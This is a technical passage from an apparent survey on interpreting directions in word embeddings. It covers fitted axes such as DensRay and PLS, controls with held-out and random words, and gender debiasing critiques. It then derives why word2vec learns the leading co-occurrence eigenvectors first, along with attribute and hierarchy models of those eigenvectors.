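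$$A=\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{l(v)\neq l(w)}d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top-\alpha_{=}\sum_{l(v)=l(w)}d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top$$

The weights $\alpha$ balance the two sums. The solution is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, which can be found in one calculation. An earlier method, Densifier, used unsquared distances and needed step-by-step optimisation, which sometimes failed.

If the two groups are the same size and the weights are equal, the spread within the groups cancels out of $A$, leaving a multiple of $\delta\delta^\top$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two group averages. DensRay then returns the same direction as semantic projection from the same words.

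Partial least squares (PLS) can use graded ratings. Its first direction is the one whose projections have the highest covariance with the ratings:

$$w_1\propto X^\top y$$

Here $X$ holds the centred word vectors and $y$ the centred ratings. The direction is the sum of the centred word vectors, each weighted by how far its word's rating is above or below the average. With two equal-sized groups rated +1 and −1, the direction is again the difference between the group averages.

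Dufter and Schütze tested DensRay on words it had not seen, in seven tests of sentiment across five languages and one of concreteness in English. They measured agreement with the true scores by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when every pair of words is in the right order and 0 when the order is random. DensRay averaged 0.581 and Densifier 0.580. For concreteness DensRay scored 0.602, so it put about 80 per cent of word pairs in the right order.

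A linear support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between the groups, did better, averaging 0.618. Several different directions can therefore predict the same concept well, and the fitting criterion determines which one is found.

### How many components to keep

When there are few data points, researchers often reduce the vectors to their leading components before fitting. Plisiecki, Leniarska and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Semantic Gradients in SSD*, show how much the number of components, $K$, can matter. They collected 349 short posts about artificial intelligence from people who had also filled in a questionnaire on narcissism. Each post became a weighted average of its word vectors, reduced to $K$ principal components $\tilde x_i$. They then predicted the writer's score for "admiration", the self-promoting side of narcissism:

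$$y_i=\alpha+\beta\cdot\tilde x_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Converting the coefficients $\beta$ back into the embedding space gives a direction called a semantic gradient. This direction is interpreted by grouping the words nearest to each end.

| | 15 components | 120 components |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the posts kept | 50% | 96% |
| Adjusted R² for admiration | 0.19 | 0.234 |
| Words at the high end | *innovation*, *partnership*, *empower* | *asean*, *maldives*, *fiji*, *rolex* |
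| Words at the low end | *misleading*, *dishonest*, *ridiculous* | *rabbits*, *squirrels*, *mulch*, *thyme* |

With 120 components the model explains more of the differences in admiration, but its word lists have no evident connection with the posts. Noise in the coefficients may be the reason. In regression, the sampling variance of the coefficient on component $k$ is about $\sigma^2/(n\lambda_k)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the scores, $n$ the number of posts and $\lambda_k$ the variance along the component. The later components have little variance, so their coefficients are the noisiest, and a gradient built from all 120 components can consist largely of these errors.

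The comparison somewhat favors the smaller model. Plisiecki and colleagues chose 15 with a formula that rewards coherent word clusters and a stable direction, so the clusters at 15 are coherent partly because of how 15 was chosen. The R² figures also come from the posts used for fitting, so they don't show which model would predict new posts better.

In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) used partial least squares (PLS) to predict ratings of 13,365 English words from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. PLS components are ordered by their covariance with the ratings, whereas principal components are computed without the ratings. They fitted the model to a random half of the words, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. For valence, R² on the held-out half was 0.601 with two components, 0.619 with three and 0.625 with four.

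Someone interested in prediction could reasonably use only the first two components. The third (p ≈ 10⁻²⁴) and fourth (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹) are also statistically significant, but with so many words, a test can detect even a tiny improvement.

Extra components needn't represent extra concepts. In one simulation, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki created ratings that depended on a single direction in the GloVe vectors, and the usual selection rule most often kept five or six components. When they used random vectors instead of GloVe vectors, it kept two. Real word vectors are correlated, so the later components mostly correct errors in the first.

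### Checks against random and unsupervised axes

Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also rotated the first three PLS components with varimax to make them easier to interpret. For valence, the third rotated axis has *industrial*, *containing* and *storage* at one end and *blessings*, *faithful* and *compassion* at the other. They checked in two ways whether this contrast was an artifact of the method.

One check replaced the GloVe vectors with random numbers and kept the real ratings. In 20 attempts for each of three ratings, the fit was never significant at the 5 per cent level, and the word lists were incoherent (*coleslaw*, *irrational*, *moray*, *cuddle*). This shows that the method doesn't find structure in noise. But random vectors lack the clusters that made even arbitrary directions look meaningful in the BERT study. A stricter control would be to keep the real vectors, shuffle the ratings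 and check whether the resulting lists still look coherent.

For the other check, they compared the third axis with the first three principal components of the same vectors. Their overlap score for the top 20 words, which is 1 for identical lists, was at most 0.14 in English and Polish and 0.29 in Spanish. The axis is not a copy of any of those components, but it could still be a mixture of leading components, because two directions at a moderate angle can have entirely different top-20 lists.

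The leading affective axis is less distinct from the unsupervised components. The first principal component of the English vectors partly resembles valence, with *insolent*, *sanctimonious* and *ungrateful* at one end and business and technical words at the other. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki attribute this to the vocabulary, which psychologists had chosen to cover a wide range of valence. They do not claim that the leading PLS axis differs from what PCA finds.

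### What held-out words and random lists can show

The basic objection to all these methods is that some direction will fit almost any list. In 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to 301 points no matter how they are labeled, unless the points are arranged in a special way. So if someone split 200 random words into two groups by coin toss, some direction would almost certainly separate the groups perfectly.

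Testing on held-out words answers this objection, since a direction fitted to coin tosses would predict new coin tosses no better than chance. DensRay's results on unseen words therefore show that the vectors contain information about sentiment and concreteness. Without held-out data, a significance test on the fitting data can still give a reason not to interpret a direction. When Plisiecki and colleagues fitted the posts to "rivalry", the hostile side of narcissism, adjusted R² was only 0.03 (p = 0.095), and they did not interpret the gradient.

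A direction can predict ratings on held-out words and still have the wrong name. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki predicted ratings of dominance with a held-out R² of 0.472. The top words on the leading axis were *elegant*, *wonderful*, *fabulous*, *lovely* and *delightful*. These words describe pleasantness, and nearly the same words top the valence axis. People tend to rate pleasant words as high in dominance, so an axis for pleasantness predicts both ratings. Testing on words that are pleasant but low in dominance, or the reverse, would show which of the two the axis tracks.

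Fitting a direction to random word lists, or to random word pairs for gender, shows how large a result any list would produce. These controls can rule out the part that the vectors share as an explanation, but not a concept closely related to the intended one.

### Removing a direction

If a direction really captured a concept, one might expect the concept to disappear when the direction is removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes in this way. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they subtracted the part of the vector along $g$ and rescaled the rest to length one:

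$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

*Nurse* then has no component along $g$. A further step makes such words equally close to both members of pairs like *grandmother* and *grandfather*.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remains after the gender direction is removed. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words, judged by their original positions between *he* and *she*, and left out words that are gendered by definition. A clustering program, given no labels, split the altered vectors into two groups that matched the original genders with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the removal.

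Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 98.3 per cent before debiasing. *Nurse* is no longer closer to feminine words such as *she*, but it remains close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. They found similar results for a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

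The clustering used k-means, which divides two groups with a flat boundary, so at least one other direction, at right angles to the deleted one, still separates most of the words by gender. This is consistent with how little the removal changes the word vectors. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with $g$ was 0.08, which implies that the direction holds only about 1 per cent of a typical occupation vector's squared length.

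One reply is that the argument disproves a stronger claim than most uses of the direction need. The direction can measure bias even if removing it doesn't remove the bias. Gonen and Goldberg call it "a great indicator of bias" and object only to treating it as all of the bias. The occupation ratings are evidence that it works as an indicator, and the clustering result doesn't weaken that evidence.

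Another reply is that removal has specific effects. *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings* (2019) tested systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a system should stay neutral when only an occupational stereotype links the two sentences. Removing the difference between *he* and *she* from GloVe raised the neutrality scores by 25 to 160 per cent, while removing random directions changed them by −6 to +3.5 per cent. However, the scores after removal were still only 0.30 to 0.52, where 1 is fully neutral, which also supports Gonen and Goldberg's point that much of the bias remains.

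One could also remove more than one direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for a subspace with several dimensions, although they used one for gender. This approach assumes that a linear subspace can represent gender bias, which *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) calls the linear subspace hypothesis. The clustering result is evidence that removing a single direction is not enough, but it does not show whether removing a larger subspace would be.

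Gonen and Goldberg's experiment also lacks a control with random directions. Similar words cluster at the ends of almost any direction, and those clusters too would remain after the direction was removed. Running the same test on random directions would show how much of the 92.5 per cent is specific to gender.

### Comparison with unsupervised directions

A fitted direction is usually a better measure of a chosen concept than any principal component. In the Google vectors, the second principal component correlates with concreteness at 0.64. DensRay's τ of 0.602 on the same vectors corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81 if positions and ratings are roughly normally distributed. The two figures come from different sets of words, so the comparison is approximate. Fitting can also find directions for concepts that account for very little of the variance, which PCA would place in low-ranked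 components or spread over many.

But fitting can only find what the researcher thought to look for. The vocabulary of Wikipedia's discussion pages appeared as a component of the Russian vectors, though nobody would have drawn up a word list for it. Fitting a direction to ten pairs of gendered words also assumes that gender is a contrast between two poles, and fitting one to a list of ratings assumes that people's scores fall along a single scale.

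PCA needs no list of concepts, but it assumes that the directions with the most variance are the ones worth interpreting, and someone still has to name them. Fitted directions can help check those names. If "government" is a good name for the second Wikipedia component, a direction fitted to a separate list of government words should lie at a small angle to it, much smaller than the angles for directions fitted to random word lists of the same length. A large angle would show only that this component is the wrong place to look for the concept, which the embedding could still represent in another direction.

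## Why word2vec learns the leading directions of co-occurrence first

The themes of an embedding's leading components must come from the text and the training procedure, because no researcher chooses them the way one chooses a word list. Word2vec's vectors end up close to the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence table, even though word2vec never computes an eigenvector. Explaining this requires knowing which table the training approximates and why it learns the strong patterns in that table before the weak ones.

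### The optimum with unlimited dimensions

Take one pair of words whose vectors have inner product $x$. Suppose the pair occurs $a$ times in the corpus and comes up $b$ times as a random pair. Its share of word2vec's objective is

$$a\log\sigma(x)+b\log\sigma(-x)$$

Raising $x$ improves the first term at the rate $a\,\sigma(-x)$ and worsens the second at the rate $b\,\sigma(x)$. The two rates are equal when $x=\log(a/b)$. Because $b$ is $k$ times the count expected by chance, this value is PMI minus $\log k$. For example, if a pair occurs 30 times where chance predicts 10, $x$ settles at $\log 3$, or about 1.1, with one random partner per true pair ($k=1$). With five, it settles at $\log(30/50)$, or about −0.5.

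This is Levy and Goldberg's result from the first section, and it holds only if every pair can have its own value of $x$. Their co-occurrence table has 36 billion cells, but a table of 500-dimensional word vectors for the same vocabulary has only about 95 million numbers, so most pairs must miss their targets. The objective penalises misses more heavily for frequent pairs, so training word2vec fits a weighted approximation to the PMI table. Finding the best such approximation is NP-hard in general, meaning no known efficient method works for every table.

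The leading directions of the shifted PMI table, with negative values set to zero, are an unreliable guide to where word2vec ends up. Levy and Goldberg computed them with an SVD, which ignores the weights, and measured how far the result fell short of the best possible value of word2vec's objective. With 500 dimensions and one random partner, the SVD fell short by 25 per cent and word2vec's own vectors by 29 per cent. With five random partners, the SVD fell short by 95 per cent and word2vec by 36 per cent.

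### A simpler loss with an exact solution

Karkada and colleagues reverse the order of the two steps. Instead of finding the exact optimum and then approximating it with few dimensions, they approximate the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) and solve the approximate problem exactly, with the limit on dimension in place from the start. They also use one table of vectors for both words and contexts. For words $i$ and $j$, with $x=w_i\cdot w_j$, the loss is

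$$a\log(1+e^{-x})+b\log(1+e^{x}),\qquad a=\Psi^+_{ij}P_{ij},\quad b=\Psi^-_{ij}P_iP_j$$

The weights $\Psi^+$ and $\Psi^-$ set how much each true pair and each random pair counts.

Near $x=0$, $\log(1+e^{\pm x})$ is approximately $\log 2\pm x/2+x^2/8$. After dropping the constant and doubling the rest, the loss becomes

$$a\left(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\right)+b\left(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\right)$$

Karkada and colleagues call a model trained on this loss a quadratic word embedding model (QWEM) because the loss is quadratic in $x$. The loss is quartic in the entries of the vectors, since $x$ is a product of two vectors.

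The approximation is accurate only for small inner products. When the inner product $x$ of a true pair is 1, the exact loss is 0.313 and the approximation (with the constant restored) gives 0.318. At $x=4$, the exact loss is 0.018 but the approximation gives 0.693. The exact loss keeps falling as $x$ grows, whereas the approximation rises after $x=2$.

Completing the square gives

$$\frac{a+b}{4}\,\bigl(x-M^*_{ij}\bigr)^2+\text{const},\qquad M^*_{ij}=\frac{a-b}{\tfrac12(a+b)}$$

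If $\Psi^+$ and $\Psi^-$ are equal, they cancel out of the fraction, leaving the normalised co-occurrence matrix M\* from the first section. The derivation also explains why M\* has limits of −2 and 2. For two words that never co-occur, $a=0$ and the best $x$ is −2, whereas the exact loss would push $x$ towards minus infinity. Church and Hanks found *doctors* and *nurses* together about 1,700 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of 7.4 (in natural logarithms) but an M\* of just under 2. For a pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts, the measures are closer, with a PMI of 1.10 and an M\* of 1. M\* therefore shrinks the values of extreme pairs, which would otherwise strongly influence a least-squares fit.

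The last step is to make every pair count equally. The loss summed over all pairs still has a weight of $a+b$ on each one. Karkada and colleagues set $\Psi^+_{ij}=\Psi^-_{ij}=1/(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)$, which makes every weight 1, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L(W)=\frac14\,\bigl\|WW^\top-M^*\bigr\|_F^2+\text{const}$$

Each row of $W$ is a word vector, so $WW^\top$ is the table of all inner products between word vectors. The double bars denote the sum of squared differences over all cells. Apart from a constant, training this model means making the table of inner products as close as possible to M\*.

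Equal weighting is a real change to word2vec, which trains on common pairs far more often than rare ones. Karkada and colleagues defend it by noting that word2vec also discards many occurrences of frequent words. The original program keeps each occurrence of word $i$ with probability $10^{-5}/P_i+\sqrt{10^{-5}/P_i}$, or always if that exceeds 1. Without discarding, two words that each make up 0.1 per cent of the text come up as a random pair 10,000 times as often as two that each make up 0.001 per cent. Discarding reduces that ratio to about 120, which makes the weights much more equal but still leaves a large difference.

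Karkada and colleagues can also solve for the optimum when each pair's weight is the product of two factors, one for each word. The solution then comes from the eigenvectors of M\* with its rows and columns multiplied by the square roots of those factors. For other weights, they don't know which approximation the model learns.

### The best approximation with few dimensions

With equal weights, a standard result in linear algebra, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, gives the answer. The closest table to M\* that $d$ dimensions can produce keeps the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, provided that those eigenvalues are not negative. The word vectors are

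$$W=V_d\,\Lambda_d^{1/2}$$

up to a rotation. The columns of $V_d$ are the top $d$ eigenvectors, and $\Lambda_d$ holds their eigenvalues. A word's coordinate along a component is thus its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, which is how the first section built the vectors for the six-word example.

If the vectors for the six words have only one dimension, the best choice is the contrast between military and music, which has eigenvalue 4.2. It gives inner products of 0.7 within a topic and −0.7 across topics, compared with 1 and −0.4 in the table. Every cell is off by 0.3, and the squared errors add up to 3.24. Using the pattern that all six words share instead, which has eigenvalue 1.8, makes every inner product 0.3. Every cell is then off by 0.7, and the squared errors add up to 17.64.

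The theorem describes the vectors before centring. In a real embedding, centring may rotate some of the directions slightly, so the principal components may not match the eigenvectors of M\* exactly.

### The S-curve of each component

The optimum gives the end of training but not the route to it. Karkada and colleagues work out the route for gradient flow, an idealised form of training that uses the whole corpus at every moment and moves downhill in infinitely small steps:

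$$\frac{dW}{dt}=\frac12\,\bigl(M^*-WW^\top\bigr)W$$

Suppose for now that the starting vectors already line up with the eigenvectors of M\*. The components then grow independently of one another. Let $v$ be the strength of a component, meaning the sum of all the words' squared positions along it (its variance times the number of words). It changes at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=v\,(\lambda-v)$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. This is the equation for a population that grows until it runs out of food. A weak component grows slowly because its growth is proportional to its own size. It then speeds up, and levels off at $\lambda$. If the starting strength is $s^2$, the full S-shaped curve is

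$$v(t)=\frac{s^2\lambda e^{\lambda t}}{\lambda+s^2(e^{\lambda t}-1)}$$

and the component reaches about half its final strength at

$$\tau=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\lambda}{s^2}$$

In the six-word example with $s^2=0.0001$, the topic contrast appears at about 2.5 and the shared component at about 5.4.

| Time | Topic contrast (λ = 4.2) | Shared component (λ = 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
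| 1 | 0.007 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 3.68 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 4.19 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 4.20 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 4.20 | 1.78 |

At time 4, *army* is at (0.84, 0.14) and *piano* is at (−0.84, 0.14). If training stopped here, the result would be close to the best one-dimensional embedding, even though each vector has two numbers.

The eigenvalue matters much more than the starting strength, which appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing $s^2$ to 0.00000001 delays the topic contrast to about 4.7 and the shared component to about 10.6, which doubles the gap between them. Each component still takes about $4.4/\lambda$ to grow from a tenth to nine-tenths of its final strength, which is 1.0 for the topic contrast and 2.4 for the shared component. Smaller starting weights therefore separate the components more clearly.

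Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, prove how small the start has to be for a given degree of separation. For an aligned start on the six-word table, their condition is a starting strength below about 0.0004. The model then stays within 0.1 of the best one-component approximation for a period, which runs from about time 3.4 to 3.8 when $s^2=0.0001$. They also treat starts that are not aligned, but assume at least as many dimensions as words, so their results don't cover embeddings of ordinary size.

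### Why strong patterns come first

Earlier work on simple neural networks found similar curves. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied a two-layer linear network that learns the properties of living things, such as that a canary can fly and an oak has bark. The network computes its output by multiplying the input by two tables of learned weights. It learns each pattern in the data along an S-curve, in a time proportional to $(1/s)\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, where $s$ is the pattern's strength in the data and $\varepsilon$ is its small starting value in the network. In an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish or trees from flowers.

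Saxe and colleagues also solved the learning dynamics of a one-layer network. At any moment, all of its patterns have reached the same fraction of their final strengths. The staged learning in the two-layer network therefore comes from multiplying two sets of learned weights. Word2vec also does this when it takes the inner product of two learned vectors. If a program adjusted the 36 cells of the six-word table directly rather than through vectors, the topic contrast and the shared component would always be equally close to their final strengths.

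Karkada and colleagues credit Saxe's earlier work with proving the aligned case in an equivalent problem. The network there learns from examples with correct answers, and the solution assumes uncorrelated inputs. Karkada and colleagues extend the result, without assumptions about the corpus, to a model that learns from running text and has far fewer dimensions than words.

### Random starting weights

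Word2vec starts from small random vectors. While they remain small, $WW^\top$ is negligible and the training equation reduces to $dW/dt\approx\tfrac12M^*W$. This amounts to multiplying the vectors by $M^*$ repeatedly, which most amplifies their component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The vectors therefore turn towards the leading directions while they are still too short to affect the loss much.

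Karkada and colleagues derive this result but don't fully prove it. They rewrite the vectors as a triangular table. Its diagonal entries measure the components, and the other entries measure how misaligned the vectors are with the eigenvectors. They drop the terms in which these misalignments multiply one another and solve the remaining equations. In the solution, the misalignments vanish as the starting weights shrink to zero, which supports dropping the terms. They do not strictly bound the dropped terms, and only conjecture that the argument "can be made rigorous".

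The derivation also gives a rough condition for two components to emerge separately. For eigenvalues $\lambda_i>\lambda_j$, it is enough that the variance $\sigma^2$ of the random starting weights satisfies

$$\ln\sigma^2\ll-\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}$$

For eigenvalues of 4.2 and 1.8, any variance well below 0.4 is small enough. For the near-tie of 3.03 and 2.97 from the section on rotation, the variance would have to be well below $10^{-108}$, which no real program uses. Components with nearly equal eigenvalues therefore tend to emerge together and may mix as they grow. Karkada and colleagues summarise their result by saying the model learns subspaces "one at a time", but this describes well-separated eigenvalues better than the many similar ones further down.

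### Approximations and the shared table

The argument uses four simplifications: the approximate loss, the equal weights, small starting weights and gradient flow. Karkada and colleagues regard the last two as conveniences. Their experiments used small batches of pairs and larger starting weights, and the components still grew at close to the predicted times. The first two change the problem the model solves, so the theory is not proven to apply to word2vec. The evidence that it does is the close match between the directions that word2vec and the simplified model learn.

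Using one table for both words and contexts is a further restriction, because the inner product of a vector with itself can't be negative. A single table therefore can't represent words that seldom occur near copies of themselves. For example, if two words often occur beside each other but each seldom occurs twice in the same window, M\* might be 1 for the pair and −1 for each word with itself. The only non-zero eigenvalue is then −2, for the pattern (1, −1), and the best fit with a single table sets both vectors to zero. Separate tables can reproduce all four cells exactly, with word vectors of 1 and −1 and context vectors of −1 and 1.

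Word2vec normally uses separate tables for words and contexts. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case, assuming that the context table starts as a rotated copy of the word table. Under this assumption, the model learns the eigenvectors of M\* whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, including negative ones, and scales each by $\sqrt{|\lambda|}$. On Wikipedia, M\* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

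In the two-word example, the words constantly occur together but lie at opposite ends of the only component because they have opposite contexts, since each occurs near the other and not near itself. If a leading component comes from a negative eigenvalue, its poles may therefore hold words that occur together in text rather than two unrelated topics.

Using a single embedding table, which cannot represent negative eigenvalues, caused little trouble in the Wikipedia experiments. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, M\* had 4,795 eigenvalues that were zero or positive, so the model ran out of dimensions long before it could have reached a negative one.

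### What follows for reading the components

The theory explains why the leading components tend to have broad themes. An eigenvalue grows with both the strength of an association and the number of words that share it. If a group of $m$ words all have an association of $c$ with one another and none with other words, its eigenvalue is $mc$. A loose group of 500 words with an association of 0.1 has an eigenvalue of 50, while a tight group of 10 words with an association of 1.5 has an eigenvalue of 15. With $s^2=0.0001$, the loose group appears at a training time of about 0.26 and the tight one at about 0.79. Thousands of words relate to government or places, so it makes sense that such themes appear before small clusters, even distinctive ones.

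A smaller embedding should also contain only the leading directions of a larger one. An embedding with 100 dimensions has the first 100 directions of one with 200, up to a rotation. Stopping training early has a similar effect if the eigenvalues are far enough apart, as in the six-word example at time 4. A component's name in a small model should therefore also apply to the same component in a larger model trained on the same text with the same settings.

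You can find the leading directions without training word2vec. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Karkada and colleagues built and decomposed M\* in about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card, while training took about two hours.

However, the proof also covers eigenvectors that have no theme people can name. It holds for any corpus, and for any symmetric table whose leading eigenvalues are positive, including a table of noise. If the associations among 10,000 words were random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue would be about 20, and the model would learn its meaningless eigenvector before it learned the tight group of ten words. The readable themes in the Wikipedia components therefore come from how people write, and the theory explains only why training picks them up.

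Even if the text consists of topics, the eigenvectors need not match them. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space*, analyses a model in which every document is a mixture of $K$ topics, and proves that the table to decompose, $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)-1$, has exactly $K-1$ directions. This table is closely related to M\*. Three topics therefore lie in a plane, as in the earlier example with military, music and gardening words, and the two eigenvectors can't match the three topics one-to-one.

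In this model, the distances between word vectors carry information about topics, since words with the same topic profile get identical vectors. But Freyaldenhoven also shows that different sets of topics can produce the same co-occurrence table, so we can't identify the true set from the table alone. Word2vec adds some distortion because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, and this logarithm usually has more than $K-1$ directions.

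Even a concept learned early may lack a single consistent direction. In *How are linear representations learned*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) consider linear networks that learn about objects with two attributes, shape and colour. They compare the direction from circles to squares among red objects with the same direction among blue ones. At the end of training, the two are parallel only if shape and colour don't interact in the inputs or don't interact in the targets. If the interaction is a quarter as strong as shape in both the inputs and the targets, their formula gives a final cosine of 0.6 between the two directions. A shape direction fitted to red objects would then be only partly right for blue ones.

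## How attributes, hierarchies and continuous scales shape the leading directions

The proof that word2vec learns leading eigenvectors holds for any co-occurrence table, so any explanation of the eigenvectors' themes has to start from how people use words. Three recent theories each assume a simple pattern in the text and derive the eigenvectors from it. The patterns are attributes that a word has or lacks, categories nested inside one another, and scales such as the time of year.

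### Attributes that a word has or lacks

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe every word by a list of attributes with two possible values, such as royal or not and female or male. They assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. If both values of every attribute are equally common, then

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}=\prod_{k=1}^{d}\bigl(1+s_k\,a_{ik}\,a_{jk}\bigr)$$

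Here $a_{ik}$ is +1 or −1 depending on word $i$'s value of attribute $k$, and $s_k$ is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1. If an attribute has strength 0.1, two words are 10 per cent more likely to co-occur when they share its value and 10 per cent less likely when they don't.

With royalty and gender as the only attributes, the vocabulary is *queen*, *king*, *woman* and *man*, and the table of ratios is

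$$\begin{pmatrix}1+s_1&1-s_1\\1-s_1&1+s_1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1+s_2&1-s_2\\1-s_2&1+s_2\end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each cell of the left-hand table with that cell times the whole right-hand table. The eigenvectors of the resulting table are products of the small tables' eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are products of their eigenvalues. Each small table has the eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2 and the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue $2s$. The four-word table therefore has one eigenvector that treats all words alike (eigenvalue 4), one for royalty ($4s_1$), one for gender ($4s_2$) and one for their combination ($4s_1s_2$). The combination has *queen* and *man* at one end and *king* and *woman* at the other, a contrast that is hard to name.

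Three attributes of strength 0.1 give eight words. The table below lists the eigenvalues for the ratios, and for PMI and M\* computed from the same ratios.

| Pattern | How many | Ratio | PMI | M\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all words alike | 1 | 8 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| one attribute | 3 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| two attributes combined | 3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| three attributes combined | 1 | 0.008 | 0 | −0.004 |

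Combinations vanish from PMI because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term per attribute:

$$\log(1+s\,a_ia_j)=\tfrac12\log(1-s^2)+a_ia_j\cdot\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s}{1-s}$$

Each term is a constant plus a multiple of $a_ia_j$, so no products of different attributes remain.

The difference matters more when the strengths are unequal. With strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the combination of the two strong attributes has an eigenvalue of 2 in the ratio table and the weak attribute has 0.8, so an unnameable component would rank above a nameable one. In PMI the combination's eigenvalue is still 0. In M\* it is 0.28, below the weak attribute's 0.69, so M\* doesn't eliminate the combination but ranks the two correctly here.

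Combinations also break analogies such as *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen*. If royalty and gender both have strength 0.5, *queen* is at (1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.5) in the ratio table, where the last coordinate is the combination. The left side of the analogy equals (1, 0.71, 0.71, −1.5), which is 2 away from *queen* but only 1.73 from *king* and *woman*, so the analogy fails. Without the last coordinate, the analogy would be exact. In the model, vectors made from PMI satisfy the analogy for any strengths, and on Wikipedia Korchinski and colleagues found that a logarithmic table did better on analogies than the ratio table.

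If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the PMI table gains extra terms that mix the attribute with a constant pattern shared by all words. Centring removes these terms and leaves only the attributes.

Many words have no value on an attribute (*table* is neither male nor female), so Korchinski and colleagues also consider attributes with a neutral value. Such an attribute produces two patterns besides the constant one. The first contrasts female words with male ones and has eigenvalue $2s$. The second contrasts gendered words with neutral ones, and its eigenvalue depends on a second strength, $f$, which sets how much more often neutral words occur with one another. Korchinski and colleagues give this eigenvalue as $6f$, but multiplying out their table gives $3f$. Gender can therefore take up two axes, and the one that separates gendered words from neutral ones may well come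 first.

When royalty and gender are equally strong, varimax picks the wrong axes in their plane. On the attribute axes, every word lies at +1 or −1 on both, so it adds 2 to the sum of fourth powers that varimax maximizes. On axes turned by 45 degrees, each word lies about 1.41 from zero on one axis and at 0 on the other, which adds 4. Varimax therefore returns one axis from *queen* to *man* and another from *king* to *woman*. Rohe and Zeng's guarantee doesn't apply, because an attribute that splits the vocabulary in half has a kurtosis of 1, far below the Gaussian's 3. ICA should do better here, since its usual measure counts departures from a Gaussian in either direction.

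Many combinations of attributes have no word, but the model's assumption that they all do matters little. Korchinski and colleagues simulated 12 attributes, kept a random 15 per cent of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the co-occurrences. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions, because an attribute's eigenvalue grows with the number of words, while the largest eigenvalue of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Across 10,000 words, an attribute of strength 0.1 has an eigenvalue of about 1,000, compared with about 20 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

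Words with several senses, such as *bank*, are a more serious difficulty for the model, and so is its assumption that attributes are independent. The distinction between bird and fish, for example, applies only to animals, and the model cannot represent attributes that depend on one another in this way.

### Categories inside categories

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, deal with such nested categories. They use WordNet, a hand-built database that links each noun to more general ones (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal), and count the steps between two words in this tree. Their assumption is that association depends only on the number of steps, is always positive and falls with distance. On Wikipedia, the average M\* of two nouns $t$ steps apart is close to

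$$f(t)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,t}$$

This gives 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four. An M\* of 0.57 means the words co-occur about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, and an M\* of 0.17 means about 1.2 times.

In an example tree of seven words, *organism* branches into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. The eigenvectors follow from symmetry, because swapping the two branches below any word leaves every distance in the tree unchanged.

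The pattern that gives +1 to *flower*, −1 to *tree* and 0 to the rest is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. Every other word is equally far from *flower* and *tree*, so their contributions to its row cancel. The row for *flower* gives $f(0)-f(2)=1.80$, and the row for *tree* gives −1.80. The matching pattern for *bird* and *fish* is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80.

The split between plants and animals has two parts, because the broad words and the specific words can have different weights. One part is *plant* against *animal*, and the other is *flower* and *tree* against *bird* and *fish*. With both scaled to length one, the table acts on them as

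$$\begin{pmatrix}1.80&0.74\\0.74&2.11\end{pmatrix}$$

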